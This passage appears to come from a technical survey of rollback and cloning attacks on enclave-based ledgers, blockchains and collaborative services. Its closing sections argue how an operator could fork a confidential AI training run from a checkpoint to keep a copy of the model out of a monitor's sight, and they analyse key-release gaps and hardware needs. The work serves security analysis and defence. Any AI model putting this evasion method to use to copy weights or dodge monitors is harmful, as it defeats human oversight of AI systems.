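The signatures in a receipt come from endorsers, which are small enclaves that store in memory the last entry of each ledger and its number of entries. An endorser can add an entry or sign a statement of the latest one, but it has no function for returning a ledger to an earlier state.

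Everything else runs outside the enclaves. An ordinary cloud storage service holds each full ledger as a chain in which every entry includes a hash of the previous one. Untrusted programs called coordinators handle requests. A coordinator first writes an append to the storage service, then sends it to the endorsers and collects matching signatures from a majority of them.

With three endorsers, a receipt needs two signatures, so at least one endorser that signs a later read also took part in the append. It will sign only for a ledger that includes the new entry, and all the signatures in a receipt must agree. The operator therefore cannot obtain a valid receipt for a read that omits the entry.

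The endorsers never communicate with one another, because the storage service has already ordered the operations. An endorser that has missed entry 51 rejects entry 52, and the coordinator sends it the missing entry. Reads are harder when a ledger is busy, because the endorsers may be at slightly different positions, in which case their signatures will not match. After several failed attempts, the coordinator attaches the read to the next append, and each endorser carries out both in one step.

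This division keeps the trusted code short. Angel and colleagues report about 2,300 lines for the endorser and the program that checks receipts, compared with 55,500 for Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, which runs its whole replication protocol inside enclaves. They warn that line counts in different languages are only a rough guide. But customers are supposed to audit this code themselves, and they could realistically read 2,300 lines.

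Endorsers have ephemeral identities, so none returns after a restart. If the operator cuts the power to all three, it can start new ones, but they will have empty memories and the wrong keys. In ROTE, by contrast, a sole owner could start a fresh group after a full outage, with its counters at zero.

Losing a majority of endorsers ends every ledger they hold. The operator cannot repair this alone, because each customer has to agree explicitly to a new ledger that starts from an old snapshot. Angel and colleagues recommend spreading endorsers over several data centres and replacing failed ones before a majority is lost.

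### Replacing the endorsers

Replacing endorsers is the most delicate part of the design because the untrusted coordinator runs it. For example, the operator might want to replace endorsers 1, 2 and 3 with endorsers 4, 5 and 6.

1. The coordinator starts the new endorsers. Each generates a key pair and an attestation for its public key.
2. The coordinator gives the old endorsers the list of new public keys. Each old endorser signs a final statement that contains the end of every ledger, the old list and the new list. It then erases its signing key.
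3. The coordinator gives the new endorsers the ledgers' latest entries, the old list and the identity of the service. They accept whatever they get and sign a statement of it, but they do not yet handle requests.
4. The coordinator shows each new endorser final statements from a majority of the old group and matching statements from a majority of the new one. It also supplies any entries that some of the old endorsers had missed.
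5. Each new endorser checks the signatures and attestations. It then adds the missing entries to each old endorser's ledgers and checks that the result is exactly the state it received in step 3. If so, it starts work.

A dishonest coordinator can lie in step 3, but the lie will fail the check in step 5. The coordinator also cannot leave out an entry that has a receipt. At least two of the old endorsers signed for that entry, and at least two supplied final statements, so the entry appears in at least one of those statements.

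It also cannot keep the old group running beside the new one, because two of the three old endorsers have erased their keys and the third cannot produce a receipt alone.

Each new group needs final statements from two old endorsers naming its list of keys, so the operator would need four statements to hand over to two groups at once. There are only three old endorsers, and each signs only one final statement. If the coordinator repeats the request with a different list, the endorser returns the statement it has already signed.

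Angel and colleagues also consider a coordinator that puts endorser 1 on the new list with endorsers 4 and 5. It collects final statements only from 2 and 3, so endorser 1 keeps its key. Every signature covers the signer's current membership list, which for endorser 1 is still the old one. The new group therefore cannot use endorser 1's signature, and the old group has only one working member, so the operator has just made its own service more fragile.

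A client that has been offline through several replacements can check the current endorsers without retracing them. It stores the service's identity, which is a hash of the first endorsers' public keys and never changes. It requests the current list of endorsers' keys and an attestation for each key. The attestations show that these endorsers run the correct code, which takes over an existing identity only after the checks in step 5.

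No requests go through during a replacement. With 100,000 ledgers the interruption lasted 0.8 seconds, and with a million it lasted 7.1 seconds and involved 1.68 gigabytes of traffic. An operator could shorten the interruption by assigning different ledgers to separate groups of endorsers.

### What was proved and how fast it runs

Angel and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof, in the verification language Dafny, that the core protocol is linearizable. Linearizability means that every operation appears to take effect at a single moment between its start and its end, so a read that begins after a write has finished must return that write or a later one. The proof assumes that the enclave hardware and the cryptography work, but it makes no assumptions about how the coordinators and the storage service behave.

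The proof does not cover the replacement of endorsers, for which there are only proof sketches. This gap is significant because a second active group would be most likely to appear during replacement. The protocol is short enough to check by hand, as in the example above, but designs in this field have failed on smaller details. The proof also covers only the protocol, not the Rust and C++ programs that implement it. The C++ version, written for Intel SGX, does not support replacement.

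The main tests ran three endorsers in AMD confidential virtual machines, each in a different availability zone of Microsoft's Azure cloud:

| Storage behind the ledger | Operation | Requests per second | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| In memory | Read or append | about 50,000 | under 2.5 ms |
| Azure Table, copied across regions | Read | about 50,000 | under 3 ms |
| Azure Table, copied across regions | Append | about 2,600 | 30–40 ms |

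The in-memory store had no replicas and would have lost everything in a crash, so the first row is a best case. With Azure Table, a limit on the storage account slowed appends, and some took as long as two seconds. Reads stayed fast because the endorsers keep a copy of the latest entry, which saves a trip to storage. SGX endorsers were slower than AMD ones, partly because every network message must cross into and out of the enclave.

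Angel and colleagues spent three person-months and wrote 1,689 lines of Java to add Nimble to HDFS, a file system for large data-analysis jobs. Their version appends a hash once every 100 operations, so at full speed the operator could still roll back the last few tens of milliseconds of operations. Some file operations took two to three times as long, but most complete analysis jobs took about as long as before because they spend little time on such operations.

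### The first start and forged endorsers

As with ROTE, an operator could create a fork at the start by setting up two Nimble services and connecting one copy of an application to each. Both services would issue valid receipts, but under different identities.

Angel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the identity of the real service is public knowledge. This is a weaker assumption than ROTE's trusted administrator, because Nimble needs only one short value that all its customers can compare. The customer still has to get that value into the application through a channel the operator does not control, for example in the attested code or together with the first secrets. The adapted HDFS requests the identity from Nimble when someone formats the file system. That is good enough for measuring speed, but a hostile operator could answer with the identity of a second service.

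Receipts also depend on attestation. A security notice from Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs in SGX enclaves, describes how researchers exploited a weakness in one generation of Intel server processors to create a forged enclave. The enclave passed as genuine on the project's test network, and the researchers gained access to confidential data. Intel considers such attacks outside the scope of its protections.

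A forgery of this kind would be worse for Nimble than for ROTE, which can tolerate a set number of compromised machines. An attacker who can forge attestations can invent three endorsers, put them on a membership list and sign receipts under the well-known identity. A client that accepts new lists based only on attestation would accept those receipts. Adding more endorsers would not help, because the attacker can invent as many as the list requires.

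Software updates are also difficult because new endorsers normally require the old group to have run the same code as they do. Customers must therefore review any code change and decide whether to accept the new group. Angel and colleagues add that nobody knows how to prove that an update arrived before an attacker exploited the flaw it repairs.

### Blockchains as the ledger

A blockchain can serve the same purpose without a separate group of endorsers. Many independent parties agree on the order of its entries, so the operator of one machine cannot change that order, and the blockchain's identity is public from the start. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 systems that combine blockchains with enclaves, some academic proposals and others in or near production, and found no consensus on how to combine the two.

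Some of the systems run smart contracts, programs whose state the blockchain maintains, inside enclaves to keep the data private. Others use enclaves to help choose who adds the next block, or for services such as key management. The largest category, with 13 systems, is layer 2 networks, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and later record the results on it. On the web page that accompanies the study, *What are TEE-based Blokchains?*, Wilde and colleagues sort the defences against forking into four kinds.

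Stateless enclaves are immune to rollback but not to cloning, and they suit only applications that need no saved state. Five of the 13 layer 2 networks use ephemeral identities, which distinguish clones but do not prevent rollback.

A fixed set of clients can detect a rollback if each client keeps a record of the state and compares it with the enclave's. Only layer 2 networks use this method. It becomes awkward when clients join, leave, go offline or behave dishonestly, and it does not stop an operator from running several clones and choosing among their random results.

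The fourth defence is to let the blockchain put the enclave's state in order, which Wilde and colleagues call state serialization. It comes in three forms that a system can combine:

- The enclave saves no state of its own and rebuilds it after a restart by replaying every transaction on the blockchain. This works only if the enclave receives the whole history. If the operator withholds the last hundred blocks, the enclave correctly computes a state that is a hundred blocks old.
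- The enclave seals its state with the number and hash of the last block it includes. A client can then judge how recent the state is, provided that the client knows how long the blockchain has become.
- The enclave records a hash of its old state and a hash of its new state on the blockchain, which accepts the entry only if the old hash matches the latest one recorded. If two clones start from the same state and both submit an update, the blockchain accepts only one.

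The third form is similar to Nimble, but it can run no faster than the blockchain. Some blockchains also give weaker guarantees than Nimble. Bitcoin and Ethereum can split temporarily and later drop one branch, so an enclave may act on an entry that then disappears.

All three forms also share a delivery problem, because the enclave's network connection runs through the operator, who can show it a genuine but shortened blockchain. To be sure of seeing everything, the enclave has to take part in the blockchain's consensus itself or reach at least one honest participant, and *What are TEE-based Blokchains?* notes that neither is easy to arrange. Nimble's nonce addresses this problem because the endorsers have to sign a number newly chosen by the application, and nothing signed earlier can contain it. An enclave that relies on a blockchain could get similar assurance by writing a fresh value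 and waiting for it to appear in a block, as Narrator does once during set-up, but every check would involve a delay and a fee.

### Two enclaves reading one ledger

Even a perfect ledger does not prevent cloning. Suppose the operator starts two instances, A and B, of an application that uses Nimble. Both can open the sealed signing key and read entry 50 with a fresh nonce and a valid receipt, and both are up to date.

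If instances A and B both try to append entry 51, one of them fails. If A succeeds, B cannot save anything until it has read A's entry and moved its attempt to position 52. The saved history therefore never forks, however many instances the operator runs, which an ordinary counter does not guarantee.

But many enclave operations are not writes. Suppose A's entry 51 withdraws a user's access to some files. If B does not read the ledger again, it will keep giving that user access. The ledger does not record B's answers, so it cannot reveal them. A second instance would not look suspicious either, because Nimble allows several processes of one application to share a ledger.

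A ledger determines the order of the entries that enclaves write to it, but not how many enclaves read those entries or what each enclave does after reading them.

An application can use the ledger to constrain more of its behaviour. If B had to read the latest entry with a new nonce before every answer, it would notice the change at entry 51. With Nimble, this would add two or three milliseconds to each answer. The operator could still choose among the clones' random results unless the application recorded its input and random seed before the draw, so that every clone got the same number.

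These measures work because the application's code requires them before it releases anything. If an enclave's code consults the ledger only at startup, the enclave and its clones can keep computing indefinitely on what they read then.

### How three platforms could be forked

Wilde and colleagues found cloning attacks on three of the 29 systems (Ten, Secret Network and Phala) and reported them to the developers in July 2024. In each case the blockchain's record stayed consistent, and the attack exploited something the enclaves did outside it.

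Ten is a layer 2 network for Ethereum whose enclaves competed for the right to propose the next rollup, a batch of transactions for the main blockchain. According to *What are TEE-based Blokchains?*, an operator could clone its enclave to improve its chances. This would make the competition unfair, but no client would receive false data. Ten's developers acknowledged the problem within three weeks and said they would address it. Ten Protocol's *Go Ten* describes a design without this competition, in which a single designated node called the sequencer produces the blocks. *Go Ten* does not present this design as a response to the attack.

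On Secret Network, an operator could clone a smart contract and return incorrect data to clients who queried it. *SGXonerated*, an earlier study of smart contracts in enclaves, had shown that related attacks could exploit weak checks on the consistency of state in practice. Its test tool broke every advertised privacy property of Secret Network's private tokens. Forks can reveal secrets as well as produce wrong answers, because an operator can run a transaction on an isolated copy, observe the result and never submit the transaction to the blockchain.

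Secret Network's changelog lists a defence against such offline forks. The network's enclaves verify that a block comes from the network before they act on it. This check prevents an operator from inventing blocks, but it does not reveal whether newer blocks exist, and every clone can verify the same blocks.

Secret Network's *Contract storage* documentation explains that an enclave can confirm that a stored value came from the right field of the right contract, but not that it is the latest value. The operator can therefore roll back some fields but not others. It might pair a secret written today with last month's list of people allowed to read it. Both values would pass the enclave's check, even though the contract never held them at the same time.

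Secret Network's developers acknowledged the cloning attack in April 2025 and said they were working on a fix. The release notes in SCRT Labs' *Releases*, which run to version 1.25.0, do not list one. They describe a new system of votes on admitting machines, which gives the network more control over who takes part, but admitting a machine does not in itself limit how many instances its owner can run.

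Accounts of the repairs differ. Ruhr University Bochum's *When trust becomes a vulnerability* reports that one of the three developers, which it does not name, has closed the gap. In January 2026, the page by Wilde and colleagues still described all three remedies as planned or in progress.

Phala is the clearest example of how a reader can fall behind a sound ledger. Its enclaves, called workers, learn about changes to a contract from the blockchain but answer queries directly. An operator could clone a worker, cut the clone off from new blocks and send clients' queries to it. The clone would answer from the last state it had received.

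Phala Network's *Clarification on Worker Node Cloning Attacks* (2025) rates the problem as low severity and says it affects only an older product. Phala argues that an operator cannot replay an old answer because each query contains a random number. This part of the reasoning is weak, since a clone can use the new random number to compute a new answer from old state. Phala's client software also checks that the worker is up to date. This safeguard is more relevant, but it runs when the client starts, and an operator could presumably isolate the worker afterwards.

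Phala Network also recommends moving to its newer cloud service, which does not take contract state from the blockchain, so this attack cannot work there. Applications on that service might still resume from an old state, however. For the older product, Phala planned to add the block number or a timestamp to every answer. A client could then notice that an answer reflected block 1,000 when the blockchain had reached block 1,200, as long as it learned the current block number from someone other than the worker's operator.

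## Detecting a fork after it has happened

Phala's planned block numbers would reveal an outdated answer but not prevent one. Counters, replica groups and ledgers can prevent forks because the enclave withholds its answer until it has ruled out a second history. With detection, the enclave answers at once, and any contradiction is discovered later. This is usually faster, but the operator can exploit a fork until somebody finds it.

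Each branch looks valid on its own, so detecting a fork requires someone to see both branches, or at least a trace of each. In the PIN attack, no honest client can compare them, and the operator would have the secret before anyone investigated. Detection works better for services whose honest clients share data and can still contest or reverse a wrong answer.

### Two clients and four operations

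The theory predates SGX. *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) considers users who share files on a server they do not trust. No protocol can guarantee that these users notice every deception immediately, but a protocol can ensure that if the server hides one change from a user, that user and the author of the change never see each other's changes again. The paper calls this property fork consistency, and it is now usually called fork-linearizability.

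Suppose Ana and Ben share an account that an enclave manages. It starts empty.

1. Ana deposits 100, and the enclave reports a balance of 100.
2. Ana deposits 50, and the enclave reports 150.
3. The operator starts a second instance from the state saved after operation 1 and connects Ben to it. Ben withdraws 30, and this instance reports 70.
4. Ana requests the balance.

The correct answer would be 120, but a fork-linearizable service cannot return it, because Ana's history would then include Ben's withdrawal after both deposits, while in Ben's history it follows only the first. An answer of 70 would omit Ana's own second deposit. The service can return only 150, which omits Ben's withdrawal. From then on, the operator has to hide all of each client's operations from the other.

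Cachin, shelat and Shraer, in *Efficient Fork-Linearizable Access to Untrusted Shared Memory*, give the exact definition. For each client, there must be an ordered history of completed operations that meets four conditions:

- It contains every operation that this client completed.
- If one operation finished before another began, it comes first.
- Every answer is the one the service would give if it carried out the operations one at a time in this order.
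- If an operation appears in two clients' histories, the same operations precede it in both, in the same order.

The fourth condition prevents the branches from rejoining and makes a fork easy to detect once clients can talk to each other directly. If Ben's latest operation appears in Ana's history, their histories must match up to that operation, so they can check years of shared use in one phone call. If the operation is missing from Ana's history even though Ben finished it before she made her latest request, the operator has forked the service.

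Without an enclave, clients have to verify one another's operations, which can require sending a lot of data. Cachin and colleagues calculated in 2007 that the original protocol would send about 380 megabytes per operation with 10,000 users. Their version needs 40 kilobytes. They also proved that, in any such protocol, a reader sometimes has to wait for another client to finish writing, even if the server is honest. A client that crashes during a write can therefore block others.

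### Lightweight Collective Memory

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), published by Brandenburger and colleagues in 2017, relies on an enclave to check operations. Each client stores only what it needs to detect a changed history: the number of its latest operation, a hash of the whole history up to that operation, and the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients has seen. The enclave keeps a table of every client's latest operation number and hash.

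A request goes through these steps:

1. The client sends the request with its stored number and hash, all encrypted.
2. The enclave compares the number and hash with the client's row in the table. If they differ, it halts.
3. It assigns the next number t, carries out the request and extends the hash: h_new = Hash(h_old ‖ request ‖ t ‖ client).
4. It updates the client's row, encrypts the service's state and the table, and passes them to the operator's system for storage.
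5. It returns the result, the new number and hash, the client's previous hash and the number of the latest majority-stable operation.
6. The client checks that the previous hash matches its own, which ties the reply to this request, and stores the new values.

If the operator now connects Ana to Ben's instance, Ana's request carries the number 3. That instance started from the state after operation 1, so its table still has Ana at number 1, and it halts because the numbers don't match. The same check catches a simple rollback as soon as a client whose operation has disappeared sends another request. This works even if the operator resets every machine it owns, because the clients' records are stored elsewhere. It also works after the service moves to another computer, unlike a hardware counter, which stays with the original machine.

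An ordinary crash need not cause a false alarm. A client that gets no reply sends the request again and marks it as a retry. If the enclave crashed before saving its state, the client's row is unchanged and the enclave processes the request normally. If it crashed after saving, the row is one step ahead and the enclave returns the saved result. The operator's system must write the state to disk before it forwards the reply. Otherwise a power cut could erase an operation after the client has received its reply, and the enclave could not distinguish this from an attack.

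### When an operation becomes stable

An operation is stable with respect to another client once that client has completed a higher-numbered operation in the same history. It is stable among a majority once this holds for more than half of all clients, counting the client that made the request.

Suppose there are three clients. Ana's operation gets number 7, and Ben's operation, which comes next, gets number 8. Ben's next request confirms to the enclave that he received the reply to operation 8. When Ana then sends another request, she learns from the reply that operation 7 is stable among a majority, even if the third client has been away throughout.

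All majority-stable operations belong to a single history, so a client can wait for an operation to become stable before doing something irreversible, such as shipping goods after a payment. The client receives stability updates only in replies to its own requests, so an idle client has to send empty requests from time to time.

LCM adds 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply, regardless of how much data they carry. Brandenburger and colleagues tested it with a key-value store in an SGX enclave on a desktop computer. With eight clients, throughput was 20 percent lower than without LCM for objects of 100 bytes and 11 percent lower for objects of 2,500 bytes. With up to 32 clients and several requests per batch, the store kept 72 to 98 percent of its throughput.

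In those tests, the server did not wait for writes to reach the disk, so the results do not cover recovery from power cuts. When the server did wait for each write, LCM with batching kept 71 to 75 percent of the throughput of the same store without LCM. In both settings, LCM with batching was much faster than a version with a simulated SGX counter, which completed about 12 operations per second.

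### Clients that are few, offline or dishonest

LCM assumes that all clients are honest and trust one another. They share a single encryption key with the enclave, so if one client gave the key to the operator, the operator could read every request and forge replies without any enclave. LCM could suit a company whose employees share a cloud service, but not a public service that the operator can join under a false name. Cachin and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol, which also assumes honest clients, is open to some attacks by clients who collude with the server.

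A lone client can detect the loss of its own operations but has no other client to compare histories with. With two clients, a majority requires both, so no new operation becomes stable while one is offline. The other client cannot distinguish this from a fork. Larger groups tolerate absences better, but if the operator isolates two of five clients, the remaining three still form a majority and do not detect the fork. Only the two isolated clients stop learning of newly stable operations, and their application has to decide how long a delay is suspicious.

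Clients also have to protect their own records. If someone restores a phone from last week's backup, the phone's number will be behind the one in the enclave's table. The enclave treats the mismatch as an attack and halts the service for everyone, so the application needs some way to readmit that client.

Clients can also stop a fork before it takes effect. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) applies this idea to federated learning, in which many devices help train one model without handing over their data. Some clients act as auditors and sign each update to the training history. An honest auditor signs only one successor to any state, so if the operator returns to an earlier state and proposes a different update, the honest auditors who signed the first update refuse to sign the second.

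The formal model in that paper lets the adversary replay any earlier record, but it assumes that the auditors refuse to sign twice. To do so in practice, they would have to remember what they had signed. Any two groups large enough to approve an update would also have to share an honest auditor, for the same reason that quorums have to overlap.

### Rollbacks that contradict other workers' records

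Large data-processing jobs often run for hours without client requests, but their enclave workers exchange messages that can reveal a rollback. *HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a rollback violates causality, the rule that an effect cannot exist without its cause.

Suppose worker A has written 50 entries to its log and sends a subtotal to worker B. B adds the subtotal to its own result and records that this result depends on A's entry 50. The operator then restarts A from entry 45 and gives it different input. A's log now has either no entry 50 or a different one, but B's result still depends on the original. Anyone who compares the two logs can see that A was rolled back.

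HarborMaster uses causal logging, which tracks those dependencies, and leaves the comparison to a separate auditing service, so workers don't have to coordinate with one another to detect rollbacks. Mishra and colleagues say that earlier detection systems either required this coordination or made the logs much larger. They ran HarborMaster in confidential virtual machines on AMD SEV-SNP, where it added 8 to 35 percent overhead to logging. The protected application still scaled linearly as they added machines.

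Causal links between log entries reveal a lost event only if a surviving event depends on it. If the operator restarts B from a state before it received A's subtotal, and no other worker has used B's result, the logs look as if A's message were delayed. If the operator rolls back both A and B to a point before A sent the message, the records of sending and receiving it both disappear, and the remaining logs agree. An auditor that had kept a copy of the missing entries could still detect the rollback, but it would need its own protection from rollback, for example through a ledger.

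Cloning a whole cluster can go undetected in a similar way. If each set of workers exchanges messages only within its own branch, every dependency in that branch has a valid cause. The operator exposes the fork only by letting a message cross between the branches or by sending both sets of logs to the same auditor.

### Clones that share a processor

CloneBuster, which Briongos and Soriente presented in *No Forking Way*, lets an enclave look for clones of itself without involving clients or other machines. It uses the processor's last-level cache, a small, fast memory that all its cores share. Each copy of an enclave can evict the other's data from this cache, though it cannot read that data.

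The enclave fills part of the cache with its own data and repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read. Reads take longer when something else has displaced the data. A clone runs the same code and uses the same part of the cache, so each copy displaces the other's data. This reveals the clone even if the operator runs the copies alternately, because the first copy's data is no longer in the cache when it resumes.

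The operating system could try to place the clones' memory pages so that they use different parts of the cache. On a typical processor, ten address bits determine where data goes in the cache. The enclave controls six of them and the operating system controls the other four. Those four bits allow 16 possible locations, called cache sets, and CloneBuster monitors all of them. Each set on the test machine had 16 slots per section of the cache. If every copy fills at least nine, two copies cannot both fit. Briongos and Soriente chose 12, because filling all 16 led to more false alarms from other programs.

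A single measurement detected clones with an F1 score of about 0.91. This score combines missed clones and false alarms into one measure of accuracy, with 1 as the best possible result. With 1,024 measurements, the score was 0.999 on an otherwise idle machine and 0.994 with a video encoder running. Monitoring slowed a set of cryptographic programs by just under 5 percent on average.

False alarms could still be a problem during long runs. When Briongos and Soriente tested BI-SGX, the application they had earlier forked with two clones, using 64 measurements at a time gave a false-alarm rate of 0.15 percent. On their 3.7-gigahertz processor, 64 measurements take at most about eight microseconds, so an enclave that monitored continuously and judged each batch separately would raise well over a hundred false alarms per second. They recommend monitoring only during critical steps, such as between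 raising a counter and sealing a file. This suits BI-SGX better than it suits a program that has to exclude clones for weeks.

The method also has gaps on a single machine. CloneBuster times its measurements with a second thread that counts continuously, so an operating system that slows this thread can make a slow read look fast. The published version does not handle this attack, though Briongos and Soriente suggest checking for irregular counts. They also leave open whether CloneBuster detects every way of interrupting the two copies.

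CloneBuster needs accurate information about the processor's cache. Briongos and Soriente argue that a cloud provider would not risk its reputation by supplying false information. They say CloneBuster is meant for intruders who have taken over the operating system, not for a malicious provider. An operator who wants to fork its own service is therefore outside the threat model.

Enclaves on different processors do not share a last-level cache, so CloneBuster cannot detect a clone on another machine. As with Narrator, this limitation matters mainly when a confidential virtual machine's disk key can move between machines. Briongos and Soriente suggest that CloneBuster could replace the trusted administrator in ROTE or the blockchain in Narrator during set-up. That would stop two groups from forming on the same machines at the same time, but it would not stop a second group from forming on other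 machines. The first group would also have to keep monitoring after set-up, or the operator could start a second group on the same machines later.

*Gyokuro* (2026), a system that lets people check whether a server holds a particular record without revealing which one, assumes that some mechanism detects forks both within a machine and between machines. Without this detection, the operator could let one instance accept a new record and issue a valid receipt, while another instance that never received the record answers clients' queries.

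## Whether a training operator could fork a run

Training a large AI model resembles the long data-processing jobs that HarborMaster protects. Many machines exchange results for weeks or months, and few or no outside clients could compare histories. The run adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, and regularly saves a checkpoint. A checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state (statistics that guide the next adjustments), the random seeds and the position in the training data. Anyone who can open a checkpoint can use the model or continue its training.

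A fork is useful to the operator only when enclaves keep the weights away from it. If the weights sit in ordinary memory and on ordinary disks, the operator can copy the files. The operator might be a cloud provider that rents machines to an AI company, or the AI company itself if a law or treaty required every copy of a model to run under a monitor. A company under such a rule could secretly train another model on other machines, but a fork would give it the existing model for little more than the cost of running it.

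### What confidential computing covers in late 2026

Most of the computation in a training run takes place on GPUs. NVIDIA introduced GPU enclaves with its Hopper generation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU enclave works only with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt the data that passes between them. The weights are unencrypted inside the GPU, where a hardware firewall protects them.

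Hopper could protect an eight-GPU server only by assigning the whole server to one customer, and its GPUs exchanged data unencrypted for speed. As late as August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed the next generation, Blackwell, for single-GPU use only. NVIDIA now says Blackwell's B200 and B300 servers support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs, with encrypted links between them.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, partly tested a B300 server. Both work at Phala, and Wilde and colleagues showed how to fork that company's older product. Two customers with two GPUs each ran side by side, and the GPUs in a pair exchanged 510 gigabytes per second. Groups of four GPUs started correctly, but Yin and Wang did not get to run computations on them, and a bug in the host's software prevented the eight-GPU test.

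The newest hardware extends protection to a whole rack. VentureBeat describes NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as the first platform to do this. The cloud provider CoreWeave now offers it, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

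A frontier run, which produces a model at the leading edge of capability, needs far more than one rack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) gives more than 100,000 GPUs as a typical figure, which would fill about 1,400 such racks. Even if every rack attests correctly and encrypts its traffic to the others, somebody still has to establish which racks belong to the run. The same problem arises in ROTE when a group first forms.

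There appears to be no public account of a frontier model trained under attestation. NVIDIA presents the Blackwell feature mainly as protection for models in use. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe its design for running attested programs on GPUs, which is meant for regulated industries that want to protect models and data on machines they do not trust. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify that developers had disclosed their training runs. Ansari also counts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the proposed tools.

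### The argument for a hidden copy

Suppose a developer did train a frontier model inside enclaves. A key service holds the keys to the checkpoints and releases them to machines that attest approved code. A monitor receives a log of what the run does. The case for a successful fork then rests on four premises:

1. The operator controls restarts, storage and the network.
2. The key service gives the checkpoint keys to any group that attests approved code, without testing whether the checkpoint is the latest or the group is the only one.
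3. The operator has enough attested GPUs for a second group.
4. The monitor receives information only from the group it is connected to.

If all four hold, the operator can run a second copy that the monitor does not observe. At checkpoint 400, for example, it copies the encrypted files and starts a second group with the same program. The new machines attest, the key service recognises the code and sends the key, and the second group resumes from checkpoint 400. Meanwhile the original group continues to 401 and reports to the monitor as usual. If the operator feeds the second group different data, the two models diverge.

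No published experiment has forked a training run in this way. Gloria Z makes the closest published argument, which is that an auditor may verify one confidential virtual machine while the operator starts another beside it that runs a different model or bypasses the monitoring. Neither machine can obtain information about the other, and the second needs nothing from the first. In a fork, however, the second group must open the first group's checkpoints. Experiments on other enclaves, such as the two-clone attack on BI-SGX, make this plausible, but extending them to training is an inference.

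### Control of restarts, storage and the network

Published work on GPU enclaves supports this premise. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who can move GPUs between virtual machines, detach and reattach them, install different firmware and refuse service at will. In the system that Yin and Wang tested, the host starts the virtual machines, assigns their GPUs and programs the switches that connect them. Setting up a new group of GPUs took 10 to 20 seconds. The customer could check that its own GPUs were healthy and attested, but could not check which software had programmed the switches or how they had been programmed.

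Frequent restarts would not look suspicious. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough to require regular replacement, so an operator could present a deliberate restart as a repair.

However, the operator cannot copy a running group, because a new virtual machine has to agree on its own keys with its GPUs and starts without the old machine's memory. The operator must start from a checkpoint instead. A large model's checkpoint is usually spread over many files written by different machines, and the operator needs a complete set from the same step. Restoring only one machine would put it out of step with the others and would probably crash the run or spoil the result. The storage system normally holds the complete set, so this requirement hinders an attacker who controls a few machines more than it hinders the cluster's owner.

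The premise would fail if an independent company stored the checkpoints and the enclaves encrypted their connection to it. The operator could still interrupt the run, but it would have no usable files to start a second one.

### Key release without a test of freshness or uniqueness

This premise is the most open to challenge because it depends on how the key service is designed. The usual advice does not rule it out. Gloria Z recommends that a service release the keys to a model's weights only after the model's provider has verified the attestation. The attestation should also be fresh and include the firmware versions. Such an attestation still would not show that the checkpoint is recent or that no other group has the key.

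A run that seals its checkpoints with a key from the processor has the same weakness, because a clone on the same machine derives the same key.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes a key service meant to prevent a second instance of a virtual machine. Before the virtual machine starts, the user registers its identifier with the service. The virtual machine and its GPU then attest, and the service issues a signing key and marks both as attested. Schambach and colleagues say this guarantees that only one instance of the virtual machine exists. A module inside the virtual machine measures the AI program and signs the result with that key, and the service releases the decryption keys if the program matches the user's policy. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also lists single-instance enforcement among the hardware defences against covert large-scale deployment.

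Such a check would take little time. On a machine with one NVIDIA H200 GPU, the complete attestation took about 1.2 seconds, and Schambach and colleagues measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine. But for the attestation test they installed the signing key by hand, which bypassed the step that is supposed to exclude a second instance. The results therefore don't show whether the check would stop a hostile operator.

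Even a working limit of one instance per virtual machine would not guarantee one instance per run. The key service has to replace machines that fail, and it cannot distinguish a machine that has stopped from one the operator has disconnected. For example, the operator could disconnect the entire group just after checkpoint 400 and report a power failure. The key service would cancel the old registrations and admit a new group, which would load checkpoint 400 and report to the monitor. The old group, which never lost power, would still have the weights and keys in memory, and it could continue unobserved if its program did not require contact with the service. Two copies of the run could then be running even though the service never had two valid registrations for the same machine.

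This attack is also an inference, but it follows from the limits of attestation. Even AMD's report IDs do not show that an earlier instance has stopped.

A single-instance rule also does not specify which checkpoint the permitted instance loads. The key service cannot simply refuse every old checkpoint, because training teams sometimes return to one deliberately, for instance when training has become unstable. It needs a record that distinguishes authorised returns from secret ones, but that record is unreliable if the operator can roll back the key service.

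### How many GPUs a second group needs

How much hardware the operator needs depends on what it wants to do with the copy. Using a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. Yin and Wang's B300 server offered 267 gibibytes of memory on each of its eight GPUs, or 2,136 in total. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, occupies about 931 gibibytes, so it would fit on one such server with room left for the calculations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has 12,500 eight-GPU servers.

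Starting the copy would not take long either. Yin and Wang loaded a 59-gibibyte model into one protected GPU in 287 seconds with standard software, and in about eight seconds with their improved version.

Training the copy further takes more machines, since the optimizer state also needs memory and the computation has to finish in a reasonable time. Gloria Z roughly estimates what an operator could do with a small hidden share. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, 1 percent of the capacity would take about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. With 100,000 GPUs, the same percentage would reach the limit in about ten days. These figures are for a model trained from scratch, whereas a forked group starts with everything the original run has learned.

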